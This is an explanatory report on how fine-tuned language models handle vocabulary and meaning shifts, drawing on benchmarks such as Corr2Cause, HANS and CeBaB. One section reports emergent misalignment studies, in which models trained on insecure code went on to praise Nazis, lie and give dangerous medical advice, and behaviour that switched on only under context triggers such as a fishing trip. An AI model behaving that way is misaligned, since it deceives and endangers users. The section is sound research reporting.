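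The table shows how many points the score changes between the familiar part and the new part. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The restaurant figures are averages over all 12 pairings of four cuisines. In the last two rows, the score is 100 times the correlation with human ratings of how similar two sentences are.

| Change | Word counts | LSTM with word vectors | BERT Base | RoBERTa |
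|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cuisine to another | −2.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | −0.9 |
| Telephone calls to letters (MultiNLI) | | | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Critics' short film reviews to viewers' long ones | −6.8 | −9.5 | −4.4 | −2.8 |
| Viewers' long film reviews to critics' short ones | −7.6 | −26.3 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Image captions to video captions | −35.4 | −37.4 | −2.3 | +0.1 |
| Headlines to other news sentences | −16.7 | −68.1 | −17.1 | −15.8 |

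The restaurant reviews come closest to a pure vocabulary shift. The dishes have different names, but the reviews are from the same site and express praise in the same way. The transformers and the LSTM all lost very little performance. Word vectors already capture which words have similar meanings, and that seems to be enough for such a mild change. Similarly, BERT did well across Amazon reviews of men's, women's and baby clothing. It did much worse when it moved from baby clothing to music, where buyers also care about different things.

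The other large losses also come from mixed shifts. The two sets of film reviews differ in length, style and authorship as well as in vocabulary. Test sets can also differ in difficulty. On questions about news articles, BERT Base lost 6.6 points when it moved from CNN to the Daily Mail but gained 3.6 in the opposite direction, so the CNN questions were probably easier. The transformers' advantage over older models is therefore clearest when several things change along with the vocabulary.

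The MultiNLI genres are close to a pure vocabulary shift for a less reassuring reason. The first sentence of each pair comes from a text in the genre, but crowd workers wrote the second, and their habits, such as putting "not" into contradictions, probably carried over between genres. A model could keep its score by relying on those habits. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026) examines this kind of robustness in fine-tuned encoders (models like BERT) and in eight large language models. Fine-tuned encoders keep much of their accuracy even with every noun deleted or the words shuffled. The paper attributes robustness on familiar sentence-pair tests to shortcuts in the data. If a model can score well without nouns, a stable score with new nouns doesn't show that it understood them.

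### Corr2Cause

Changing the wording hurts performance most on Corr2Cause, which Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each example lists the correlations among two to six variables and makes a causal claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and no other variables exist. Then A and B must both cause C, so the claim that A directly causes C is valid. If the text says only that A correlates with B, the claim that A directly causes B is invalid, because B might cause A instead.

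A program produced the examples and their labels. It generated the possible causal graphs, grouped those that imply the same correlations, and marked a claim as valid only if it holds in every graph of its group. The dataset has 207,972 examples but a vocabulary of only 65 tokens.

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on it and then changed the test questions in two ways. For the paraphrase test, they reworded the claims, so "A directly causes B" became "A directly affects B". For the renaming test, they reversed the alphabet, so A, B and C became Z, Y and X. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of valid claims a model finds with how often it is right when it calls a claim valid. Always answering "invalid" would be right about 85% of the time but score an F1 of 0, and random guessing would score about 20.

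| Fine-tuned model | Original | Paraphrased | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.74 | 55.45 | 67.87 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.92 | 52.24 | 49.47 |
| GPT2-Large | 94.29 | 55.95 | 31.99 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.52 | 65.01 | 46.96 |
| BERT-Base | 69.29 | 61.13 | 35.20 |

Paraphrasing lowered the 17 models' scores by 8 to 41 points, and renaming lowered them by 27 to 62. Renaming did more harm than paraphrasing to 15 of the models. The exceptions were two versions of RoBERTa that had already been trained on MultiNLI to judge sentence pairs, one of which had the best original score. Every model still did better than random guessing.

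Both changes count as vocabulary shifts because they alter only the words for a relation or a variable, which is a change in P(x | c), and leave the causal problem and its right answer the same. The paraphrase test isolates this kind of shift better than the renaming test. In the fine-tuning data, phrases such as "a cause for", which expresses indirect causation, tended to appear with invalid claims. In the test set, only about 8% of claims about indirect causation are valid, compared with about 16% of those about direct causation. The paraphrase expresses the same relation, so it preserves this correlation. Variable letters have no meaning outside the problem, yet "for D but" also tended to appear with invalid claims. Renaming the variables removes that cue along with the familiar letters, so part of the drop in performance may come from losing a shortcut.

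The errors of RoBERTa-Large MNLI after renaming are consistent with this. Before renaming, the model recognised 94% to 100% of the valid claims about indirect causation, but afterwards it recognised only 18% to 30% of them. When it called such a claim valid, it was still right 83% to 91% of the time. It had apparently defaulted to "invalid", the usual answer for claims of that type.

### Later work on causal questions

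Reasoning models now do far better on Corr2Cause without fine-tuning on it. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, got an F1 of 66.28 from OpenAI's o3-mini with a single prompt, and 83.83 with four prompts that led it through a standard algorithm for causal discovery. DeepSeek-R1 scored 64.57 and 79.83. These scores are for the original wording. A model that never trained on the templates is less likely to depend on them, but only a test with new wording can confirm that.

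In *Structured Thinking Matters*, Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) had Qwen3-32B draw a graph of the stated correlations before it answered, which raised its F1 from 32.71 to 48.26. They write that the method still works with new names and paraphrases but give no scores for either, so the size of any remaining drop in performance is unknown.

In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) gave the language model even less to do. It answered yes-or-no questions about what would change if someone intervened on a variable, and a separate program used the answers to choose among possible graphs. This method matched the performance of fine-tuned models on Corr2Cause. Roy and Parbhoo also prove that certain idealised forms of fine-tuning cannot reliably distinguish graphs with nearly identical correlations. The proof is about how hard the causal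 problem is, so it doesn't explain why new names lower the score when the problem stays the same.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, come closer to repeating the paraphrase test on a newer fine-tuned model. In their problems, the model must find the size of a causal effect from a set of probabilities. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model in several ways, including supervised fine-tuning, which teaches it to imitate worked solutions, and online reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers among solutions it writes itself. They then had DeepSeek-R1 rephrase the test problems without changing the numbers or the solution.

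| Model | Original wording | Rephrased |
|---|---|---|
| 14B after a short initial training | 51.0% | 47.0% |
| 14B after supervised fine-tuning | 70.2% | 62.2% |
| 14B after online reinforcement learning (average of two methods) | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, not fine-tuned on the task | 57.0% | 65.2% |

These losses are far smaller than those on Corr2Cause, possibly because the training problems named their variables in several ways, including random four-letter strings. The two experiments differ in too many other respects to be sure. DeepSeek-R1's gain suggests that the rephrased problems were no harder in themselves, but DeepSeek-R1 also wrote them and may do better with its own wording.

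Size doesn't explain the differences well either. After supervised fine-tuning, a 7-billion-parameter model lost 10.3 points and a 32-billion-parameter model lost only 2.2. After the better of the two reinforcement learning methods, both lost about 8 points.

### Missing keywords in code

Programming languages have a small fixed vocabulary, so researchers can remove a single word from the fine-tuning data. Hajipour, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *SIMSCOOD*, did this with keywords such as "else" and "while". Each time, they left out all programs containing one keyword, about 3% of the data, and tested the model on programs of that kind. The tasks were writing Java code from a description and repairing faulty code.

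They compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, with LoRA, which freezes them and trains a small add-on, here with less than 1% as many weights as the original model. With all the data, the two methods did about equally well. The table shows the share of its full-data score that each method kept without the keyword, averaged over five missing elements per task. The last column shows LoRA's share after the researchers put back half of the missing programs.

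| Task and model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | LoRA, half restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: CodeT5 | 16% | 35% | 100% |
| Writing: CodeT5+ | 48% | 69% | 79% |
| Writing: Code Llama 13B | | 65% | 86% |
| Repair: GraphCodeBERT | 1% | 2% | 78% |
| Repair: CodeT5 | 10% | 29% | 86% |
| Repair: CodeT5+ | 21% | 37% | 81% |
| Repair: Code Llama 13B | | 44% | 88% |

Only these tests concern vocabulary, and even they don't fully isolate it. Removing "else" from the data also removes a way of structuring a program, whereas removing "long" or "true" comes closer to removing just a word. The repair task fits the definition of vocabulary shift better than the writing task, where the missing word belongs to the answer and not to the text the model reads.

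Hajipour and colleagues also left out programs of certain lengths. Without the shortest or longest programs, CodeT5 kept none of its score on the writing task after full fine-tuning and 25% with LoRA. In another test, which they call "semantic", they removed groups of programs with a similar function, such as those that set a property. Neither test is mainly about words, and the "semantic" one doesn't test semantic shift as this report uses the term.

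The scores probably exaggerate the failures, because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference program token for token. In one example, Code Llama wrote a function that did what the description asked, but it was marked wrong because it left out a check for old versions of Android and the "else" branch that went with it.

### Preference tuning across domains

Many developers now follow supervised fine-tuning with preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one marked as better. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested how well the results carry over to new kinds of text. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to summarise Reddit posts and then had it summarise news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO, the first method in the table, learns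 from a fixed set of pairs. GRPO has the model write new answers, which a second model scores.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Wins on Reddit posts | Wins on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any tuning | 44.97% | 15.96% | 29.01 |
| DPO | 89.87% | 58.09% | 31.78 |
| GRPO | 62.57% | 58.78% | 3.79 |

The paper's conclusion that DPO specialises too much in its training domain, and that GRPO avoids this, is stronger than its figures support. The untuned model's win rate was already 29 points higher on Reddit than on news. Training with DPO on Reddit data raised the win rate by 45 points on Reddit and 42 on news, so most of the improvement carried over. GRPO's gap is small because it did worse on Reddit, not because it did better on news. The pattern reversed with a second model, OLMo-3-7B, where the gap was about one point or less for DPO and 8.3 points for GRPO.

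Moving from Reddit to news changes the style, the subject and what counts as a good summary, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of vocabulary. A second test comes closer, because it moves from engineering questions to cooking questions on the same site. The gaps there stayed within about 8 points in either direction, partly because the judge was lenient. Models trained on engineering answers tended to treat cooking as a matter of heat and fat, and their win rates fell by 3 to 4 points when Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style.

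### Small changes of wording in current models

Tests on general-purpose models without task-specific fine-tuning mostly find small losses. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026), 23 models answered questions reworded without changing their meaning. On SQuAD, a reading test, changing the words lowered the F1 score by 3.38 points on average, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 2.72. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changing the words caused a statistically significant loss for 22 of the 23 models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) finds that every model gets worse under some kind of change, but the stronger ones handle rewording well.

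*Vernier* (2026) cites earlier work in which renaming variables lowered mathematics scores by several points. Its own tests take causal questions, including those in the CLadder dataset, and replace the variable names with placeholders while keeping the causal graph and the answer the same.

### Known words in an unfamiliar task

Vocabulary shift now matters little for restaurant reviews, because large models have seen so much text that few words are new to them. But most of the failures above involve words that the models already knew and that were new only to the task. The Corr2Cause paraphrases use common words such as "affects" and "influences", X, Y and Z are among the most familiar names for variables, and the code models had seen "else" in pretraining. Entirely new words do still appear, and the invented strings in COGS lowered T5-base's accuracy even in familiar roles.

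Suppose a restaurant review says "They comped our dessert", and the word "comped" doesn't appear in the fine-tuning data. A model can learn from pretraining that the dessert was free, and from fine-tuning that reviewers praise generosity. But it can also score well by linking the label directly to words in the fine-tuning examples, such as "free" and "generous". Both solutions do equally well on held-out reviews with the same words, but the model needs the link between generosity and praise to classify the review with "comped". The word-by-word solution is unusually easy on Corr2Cause, which has only 65 tokens to learn, whereas restaurant reviews can praise a meal in thousands of ways.

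The same problem can arise with an instruction. Chen and colleagues used problems in which one line names the type of causal effect to calculate. When they removed this line and paraphrased the rest, the model trained with supervised fine-tuning dropped from 70.2% to 39.5%, while those trained with online reinforcement learning still averaged 89.6%. Removing the line takes away information as well as familiar wording, so this isn't a pure vocabulary shift. But the remaining text was evidently enough to solve most of the problems, and the supervised model had come to depend on being told which method to use.

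A model may also understand a word without using it in its answers. Hajipour and colleagues found that all their models sometimes wrote keywords missing from the fine-tuning data. They did so more often after LoRA than after full fine-tuning, so the models had kept some of their knowledge from pretraining. A few examples of the word in use made a large difference. When the researchers put back half of the missing programs, only about 1.5% of the fine-tuning data, every model trained with LoRA reached at least 78% of its full-data score.

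## What happens when the correlations between concepts change?

A fine-tuned model can fail on texts with no unfamiliar words because a concept that predicted the label during fine-tuning no longer does. The drop in performance ranges from almost nothing on some collections of reviews to more than 40 percentage points on some logic problems. Chatbots have a related problem, in which a behaviour that the fine-tuning data paired with one subject also appears in conversations about others.

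### Food and praise in real reviews

In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested something very close to the restaurant example on real data. They used reviews from Yelp, IMDB, Amazon's shoe department and the booking site OpenTable (the CeBaB dataset), plus BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. CeBaB came with human labels for concepts such as food and service. For the other datasets, GPT-3.5 listed the concepts in the texts, and the researchers picked frequent ones that shouldn't affect the answer. GPT-3.5 then labeled twice which texts mention those concepts, and the researchers kept only the labels that matched both times. For the concept "service" in CeBaB, GPT-3.5 matched 90.4% of the human labels, while agreement among five human annotators averaged 92.9%.

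To measure a shortcut, let Δ be the model's accuracy on texts that mention the concept minus its accuracy on texts that don't, computed separately for each label. With two labels,

Bias@C = Δ(positive) − Δ(negative).

A Bias@C of 0 means that mentioning the concept favours neither label, and a value above 0 means that it pushes the model towards "positive". For five-point ratings, the measure is an average over pairs of ratings. In the restaurant example, Bias@C equals 2(*f* − *b*), where *f* and *b* are the accuracies on reviews that fit and break the link. A classifier that answers "praise" for food and "complaint" for everything else therefore has a Bias@C of 200 points. Reversing the link from 90% to 10% lowers accuracy by 0.4 times Bias@C, so a value of 15 corresponds to a loss of about 6 points.

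Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the small model DistilBERT and Llama 2 7B on each original dataset and on biased versions of it. To make a biased version, they removed the texts that mention a concept and have the rarer kind of label. In the food version, for example, every review that mentions food is positive. The shift from the biased data to a balanced test is almost purely semantic, as with the selected restaurant reviews. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the original training data, then the figure for the biased data. Accuracy covers only test texts that mention the concept.

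| Dataset and concept | DistilBERT, Bias@C | DistilBERT, accuracy | Llama 2, Bias@C | Llama 2, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, food | 3.4 → 3.9 | 97.1% → 97.6% | 2.6 → 2.6 | 98.8% → 98.8% |
| IMDB, music | 12.1 → 8.3 | 88.9% → 89.3% | 5.4 → 6.7 | 95.7% → 96.2% |
| Amazon shoes, colour | 1.4 → 15.0 | 55.5% → 48.2% | 3.9 → 7.9 | 59.1% → 59.4% |
| CeBaB, food | −0.7 → 14.9 | 74.1% → 58.1% | 3.0 → 3.7 | 75.6% → 65.1% |
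| BoolQ, history | 5.2 → 50.6 | 57.9% → 55.2% | 0.8 → 2.7 | 80.4% → 78.8% |

The food concept made almost no difference on Yelp but a large one on CeBaB. One likely reason is that Yelp has 34,184 training reviews and only two labels, and a model that already gets 97% of them right gains little from a shortcut. Yelp's food reviews were also mostly positive before filtering, so the filter changed less. By contrast, BoolQ has 2,393 training examples, and DistilBERT did little better than guessing on it, so "answer yes if the passage is about history" may have been about the best rule it could learn.

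The shortcut accounts for only part of the loss in accuracy. When the biased CeBaB data contained no critical reviews of food, accuracy also fell on reviews that don't mention food, from 69.5% to 61.2% for DistilBERT and from 74.0% to 62.0% for Llama 2. The filter had removed many of the examples from which a model learns what a low rating looks like. Llama 2's Bias@C barely changed, so the missing examples are probably the main cause of its ten-point loss.

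A high Bias@C doesn't prove that a model has learned a shortcut. For music in film reviews, Bias@C was 12.1 with the original training data and lower with the more biased data, whereas a learned shortcut would have raised it. Perhaps people who praise a film's music write reviews that are easier to classify. The change in Bias@C between two training sets is better evidence of a shortcut than either value alone.

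Bias@C changed less with prompting than with fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 classified reviews using eight labelled examples in its prompt. In the biased prompts, the four examples with the concept had one label and the four without it had the other. Compared with balanced prompts, these changed Bias@C by less than 4 points for all twelve review concepts, mostly in the direction of the examples. The fine-tuned models were different models trained on thousands of examples, so the comparison doesn't show that prompting itself is safer.

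Zhou and colleagues argue that the models learned a link to the concept as a whole rather than to a few words. When they hid the ten words most closely associated with each concept during DistilBERT's training, Bias@C fell only from 12.1 to 8.3 for music and from 11.6 to 10.3 for the style of shoes. But reviewers mention music in far more than ten ways, and a model that had memorised a hundred words would also keep most of its bias. Distinguishing between these explanations would require a test with words for the concept that never appeared in the fine-tuning data.

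### The same logic problems, sampled in two ways

In reviews, it is hard to be sure that only one correlation has changed. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) avoids most of this difficulty by using artificial logic problems. A problem might state that Alice is smart and cautious and that anyone smart and cautious is sad, then ask whether Alice is sad. The answer is "true" if the facts and rules prove that she is, and "false" otherwise. All problems use the same sentence templates and the same 150 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings don't affect the answers.

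There are two natural ways to generate such problems. Rule-priority sampling draws the facts and rules at random, then computes which adjectives they prove. Label-priority sampling picks at random which adjectives are true of Alice, then draws facts and rules consistent with that choice. Both methods can produce every possible problem, but in different proportions. Zhang and colleagues generated 560,000 problems with each method and fine-tuned BERT on each set. The table gives accuracy by the number of reasoning steps a problem requires.

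| Fine-tuned on | Tested on | 0 steps | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |

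The researchers also showed that BERT was large enough for the task by setting its weights by hand so that it solved every problem of up to ten steps. A model trained on both kinds of problem together was again nearly perfect on both, but its accuracy was 55.2% on six-step problems from a slightly altered version of label-priority sampling.

This happens because even simple counts can be used to predict much of the answer. Adding a rule cannot make a provable statement unprovable, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely the answer is "true". Among rule-priority problems with 80 rules, 92.7% of answers are "true". The number of facts and the average rule length also help predict the answer, and all these correlations differ somewhat between the two sampling methods.

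This is close to a pure semantic shift because the words, templates and laws of logic stay the same while the correlations between a problem's properties change. It isn't entirely pure because some kinds of problem also become more common. In a cleaner experiment, Zhang and colleagues discarded rule-priority problems until "true" and "false" were equally common at each number of rules up to 80, while keeping the proportion of problems with each number of rules the same. On six-step problems from this balanced set, the original model's accuracy was 88.3% instead of 95.5%. A model fine-tuned on the balanced set scored 68.1% on six-step label-priority problems, compared with 57.3% for the original model.

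So one shortcut accounts for only part of the failure, and removing several at once quickly becomes impractical. When a problem has 15 facts, the answer is "true" 90.8% of the time. If the average rule length and the number of rules are also fixed at particular values, this rises to 99.1%, and balancing the labels for those problems requires generating at least 55.6 times as many problems as before. BERT's failure shows that a model can reach near-perfect accuracy on half a million varied examples by using the wrong rule. BERT dates from 2018, so its failure doesn't show that current models can't do logic.

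### Word overlap, model size and training length

Word overlap between two sentences is a borderline case between wording and meaning. It predicts the label in tasks such as MultiNLI, so it counts as a concept, and a change in its correlation with the label is a semantic shift. But rewording one of the sentences can remove the overlap without changing either one's meaning, so a vocabulary shift can also mislead a model that relies on overlap.

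Bandel and colleagues fine-tuned models of two sizes on MultiNLI, for either one or six passes over the data, and tested them on HANS sentence pairs that share words. The second sentence follows from the first in only half of these pairs. It doesn't follow in pairs such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". The figures are medians of six runs.

| Model | Passes | MultiNLI | HANS, follows | HANS, doesn't follow |
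|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 1 | 83.8% | 97.3% | 3.6% |
| BERT base | 6 | 84.5% | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| BERT large | 1 | 84.9% | 91.1% | 27.6% |
| BERT large | 6 | 85.8% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 1 | 85.9% | 99.4% | 9.7% |
| RoBERTa base | 6 | 87.1% | 98.0% | 76.8% |
| RoBERTa large | 1 | 87.8% | 99.8% | 81.4% |
| RoBERTa large | 6 | 89.3% | 99.6% | 92.4% |

Larger models and longer training both reduced the reliance on overlap, though this barely shows in the ordinary test scores. The paper measures reliance by the difference between the last two columns, which can make a model look better than it is. For BERT base, longer training cut this difference from 93.7 to 18.5 points, but average accuracy on the two halves rose only from about 50% to 53%, so the model relied less on overlap without learning a rule that worked much better than guessing.

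The benefits also vary by task. When judging whether two questions mean the same thing, the best model correctly judged only 42.0% of the pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. On a test of whether a passage answers a question, using a larger model halved the reliance on overlap, but six passes were practically no better than one.

Fewer than 0.1% of MultiNLI's training examples contradict the overlap rule, so the models that stopped relying on it had to learn from very few cases. Bandel and colleagues suspect that larger models acquire the ability to do this in pretraining. Their evidence is indirect. Larger models predicted common sentences only slightly better than smaller ones did, but predicted unusual sentences much better, with 15% to 33% lower perplexity.

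### When the rule itself has changed

Learning from rare counterexamples helps only if the rule they support still holds. If the correct label for the same concepts has changed, a model that learned the old rule more thoroughly may do worse. Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn (2025), in *Generalization vs Specialization under Concept Shift*, worked out when this happens for ridge regression, a method that fits a straight-line rule to data and penalises large coefficients.

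Suppose each example has many numerical features *x*, and the quantity to predict is β · *x* plus noise in the training data, but β′ · *x* in the test. In the simplest case, all features vary equally and independently. Without any training data, ridge regression predicts 0 for everything, and with unlimited data it learns β exactly. The errors, leaving out noise, are

no data: ‖β′‖²

unlimited data: ‖β − β′‖² = ‖β‖² − 2β · β′ + ‖β′‖².

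More data therefore helps only if

β · β′ / ‖β‖² > ½.

The left side measures how much of the old rule remains. If the penalty is optimal for the original data, the error moves steadily from the first value to the second, so below this threshold any amount of training data makes the predictions worse.

The theory covers shortcuts that stop working. Let *q* be the share of the old rule's strength, measured by squared coefficients, that belongs to features whose effect stays the same. If the other features become uninformative, the ratio is *q*, so more data helps as long as *q* is greater than one half. If their effects reverse, the ratio is 2*q* − 1, and *q* must be greater than three quarters for more data to help.

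If every restaurant review states its sentiment plainly, the ideal rule gives the topic no weight. Reversing the topic proportions then leaves β unchanged, and with enough data the error goes to zero even on the reversed reviews. If many reviews are as vague as "We had the soup", the ideal rule relies partly on the topic, and that part fails after the reversal. If the site redefines "praise", β changes even for plain reviews, and no method for removing shortcuts can help.

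When some features vary more than others, those that vary little take longer to learn. If only the effects of these features change, more data first helps and then hurts. Nguyen and colleagues found similar patterns in a small transformer that solved regression problems from examples in its input. Under strong shift, more data also reduced the accuracy of simple classifiers of digits and clothing. None of these experiments used text.

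More fine-tuning data can fail to help even when the rule hasn't changed. The rule in the logic problems stayed the same, yet 560,000 examples weren't enough for BERT to learn it. A more direct way to check whether the rule has changed is to apply the old labelling instructions to some plain texts from the new source and ask the people who run that source whether the labels are still right.

### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

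For a chatbot, the equivalent of the label is again a property of the answer, such as whether it is harmful. If all the fine-tuning examples are about one subject, they don't show whether a behaviour should apply only to that subject or to every conversation. Unlike the restaurant classifier, which relies too much on the topic, a chatbot may rely on it too little and carry the behaviour into conversations about other subjects.

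The best-known case is emergent misalignment, first reported in 2025. In the original experiment, as described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned models such as GPT-4o to answer coding requests with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

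In a control version of the data, the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that models trained on this version did not show the wider misbehaviour, and neither did models trained on secure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) adds that models trained on the educational version still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained without this framing. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the wider misbehaviour, which seems to depend on what the request makes the code mean, such as helping a teacher or deceiving a customer.

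Later tests showed that the educational control models behaved well by default but had learned to behave badly in a certain context. *Inoculation Prompting* found that when these models were told "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", a small fraction of their answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues also found significant misalignment in GPT-4.1 when the test prompts included cues from the educational training prompts.

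Counterexamples in the training data can teach this kind of link, which a test limited to everyday questions would miss. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish and contained poison while the rest were harmless. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but when they changed "a road trip" to "a fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mix was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 25.0% when they asked for the answer as a Python string.

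Model size and training length seem to have the opposite effect from word overlap. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. Only 2 of 12 open models became more misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, including GPT-4o, the correlation between size and the increase in misalignment was 0.67. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment dropped in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5. The exact size threshold is uncertain because so few models had more than 200 billion parameters.

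Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the models had on average learned 93% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. The contrast with word overlap may arise because MultiNLI contains a few examples that contradict the overlap rule, which models can learn from with longer training, while the insecure-code data contain no examples that contradict misbehaving everywhere.

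How far a behaviour spreads is partly predictable. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe or flattering answers in one field, such as medicine, and measured how often the same behaviour appeared in others, such as home repairs. If *p* is the rate in the training field and *r* the rate in another field, then approximately

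Φ⁻¹(*r*) = α + β Φ⁻¹(*p*),

where Φ⁻¹ is a function that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and α and β are constants for each pair of fields. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the same line. To check the prediction, they fitted the line to four models and applied it to the fifth. This worked well for flattery (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) but less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

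How widely a fine-tuned habit spreads also depends on the system prompt used in training. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, taught two models habits such as mentioning goblins under 15 different system prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts appeared mostly under those prompts. Habits spread less when the model's internal representation of the training prompt, measured before fine-tuning, differed more from that of its default prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

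### Old names for birds

Fine-tuning can also spread a behaviour that is harmless and hardly noticeable in the training data. In December 2025, Betley, Cocola and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4.1 for three passes over 208 examples. In each example, the user asked for the name of a bird species, and the answer was a name that people used in the 19th century but no longer use. Afterwards, the model often behaved as if it were the 19th century, even in conversations unrelated to birds. It described the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention and said there were 38 US states.

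On the surface, the training data contain only a vocabulary shift, since the answers use older names for birds. But these names also suggest when the speaker lived, much as "scrummy" suggests a British reviewer. In GPT-4.1's pretraining texts, old bird names presumably appeared alongside mentions of telegraphs and a smaller United States. The fine-tuned model kept these associations in conversations with present-day users, where they no longer hold.

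Betley and colleagues explain the result with Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis *H* about how the assistant behaves and training data *D*,

P(*H* | *D*) ∝ P(*D* | *H*) · P(*H*).

A modern assistant would almost never give only outdated bird names, so the data are strong evidence against the hypothesis that the assistant is modern. The data fit two other hypotheses equally well, that the assistant is from the 19th century in general or only when asked about birds. The choice between them depends on P(*H*), how plausible each was before fine-tuning. Pretraining includes many 19th-century speakers and presumably none who are modern except on the subject of birds, so the broader hypothesis starts out more plausible. The researchers offer this explanation after the fact and don't claim it can predict the effects of fine-tuning on another dataset.

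### Political views

Views on economics and crime often go together in writing, so fine-tuning a model on one may change the other. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers, written in dry academic prose that mentioned no parties or politicians. Each model then moved in the corresponding direction on most other topics, including criminal justice and the environment. When they instead put five of the training examples in the original model's prompt, its answers moved the same way but much less. The original model therefore already linked these views, and fine-tuning amplified the links.

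They also report more extreme answers, but ideology may not be the whole explanation. On a scale from 0 to 1, the right-leaning economics model's extremity rose from 0.09 to 0.28 on prompts that invited hard-right views and from 0.11 to 0.31 on prompts that invited hard-left views. A shift to the right would not explain the second increase, so fine-tuning may also have made the model more willing to go along with leading questions.

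Two other studies examine how these changes spread between topics. Zhang, Yang and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, distinguish neurons that affect a model's stance on many political topics from neurons specific to one. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) measures how the effects of fine-tuning vary with semantic distance, which is how far a question's meaning is from the training data. After fine-tuning on liberal or conservative conversations, models changed most on direct political questions and less on more distant ones, though the training still affected results on a separate test of gender bias. The study also trained models on invented documents that presented facts about subjects such as factory farming. This changed the models' attitudes on closely related questions, but not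 on loosely related ones or in practical tasks. Training on opinions in conversations therefore seems to affect more distant topics than training on facts in documents.

A model fine-tuned on one concept may not adopt the views that people readily associate with it. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts, expecting each model to adopt the politics of its region. Both models' political answers changed noticeably, but they didn't shift in a clear partisan direction and were similar across the two models. The models also contradicted themselves more often, so some of the change may reflect less coherence rather than different views.

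## Do the two effects come apart in the same model?

The same model can be far more sensitive to one shift than to the other, and which shift does more harm can depend on the task. Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, fine-tuned a small language model on logic questions and on causal questions. Familiar words in unusual combinations hurt performance more than invented words did on the logic questions, but the reverse was true on the causal questions. The invented words removed familiar associations along with familiar words, so the experiment only partly separates vocabulary shift from semantic shift. Other studies find that a good score on one kind of new text often doesn't predict a good score on another.

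### Two tasks and three test sets

The logic questions come from PrOntoQA, which *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced to test step-by-step deduction. Each question states some facts about categories and asks whether a claim about one individual is true. For example, if Wren is a tabby, tabbies are cats, cats are mammals and mammals are furry, then Wren is furry. A program picks a chain of three to ten categories, follows it upward for the required number of steps and turns the result into sentences. It also adds irrelevant facts to make guessing harder.

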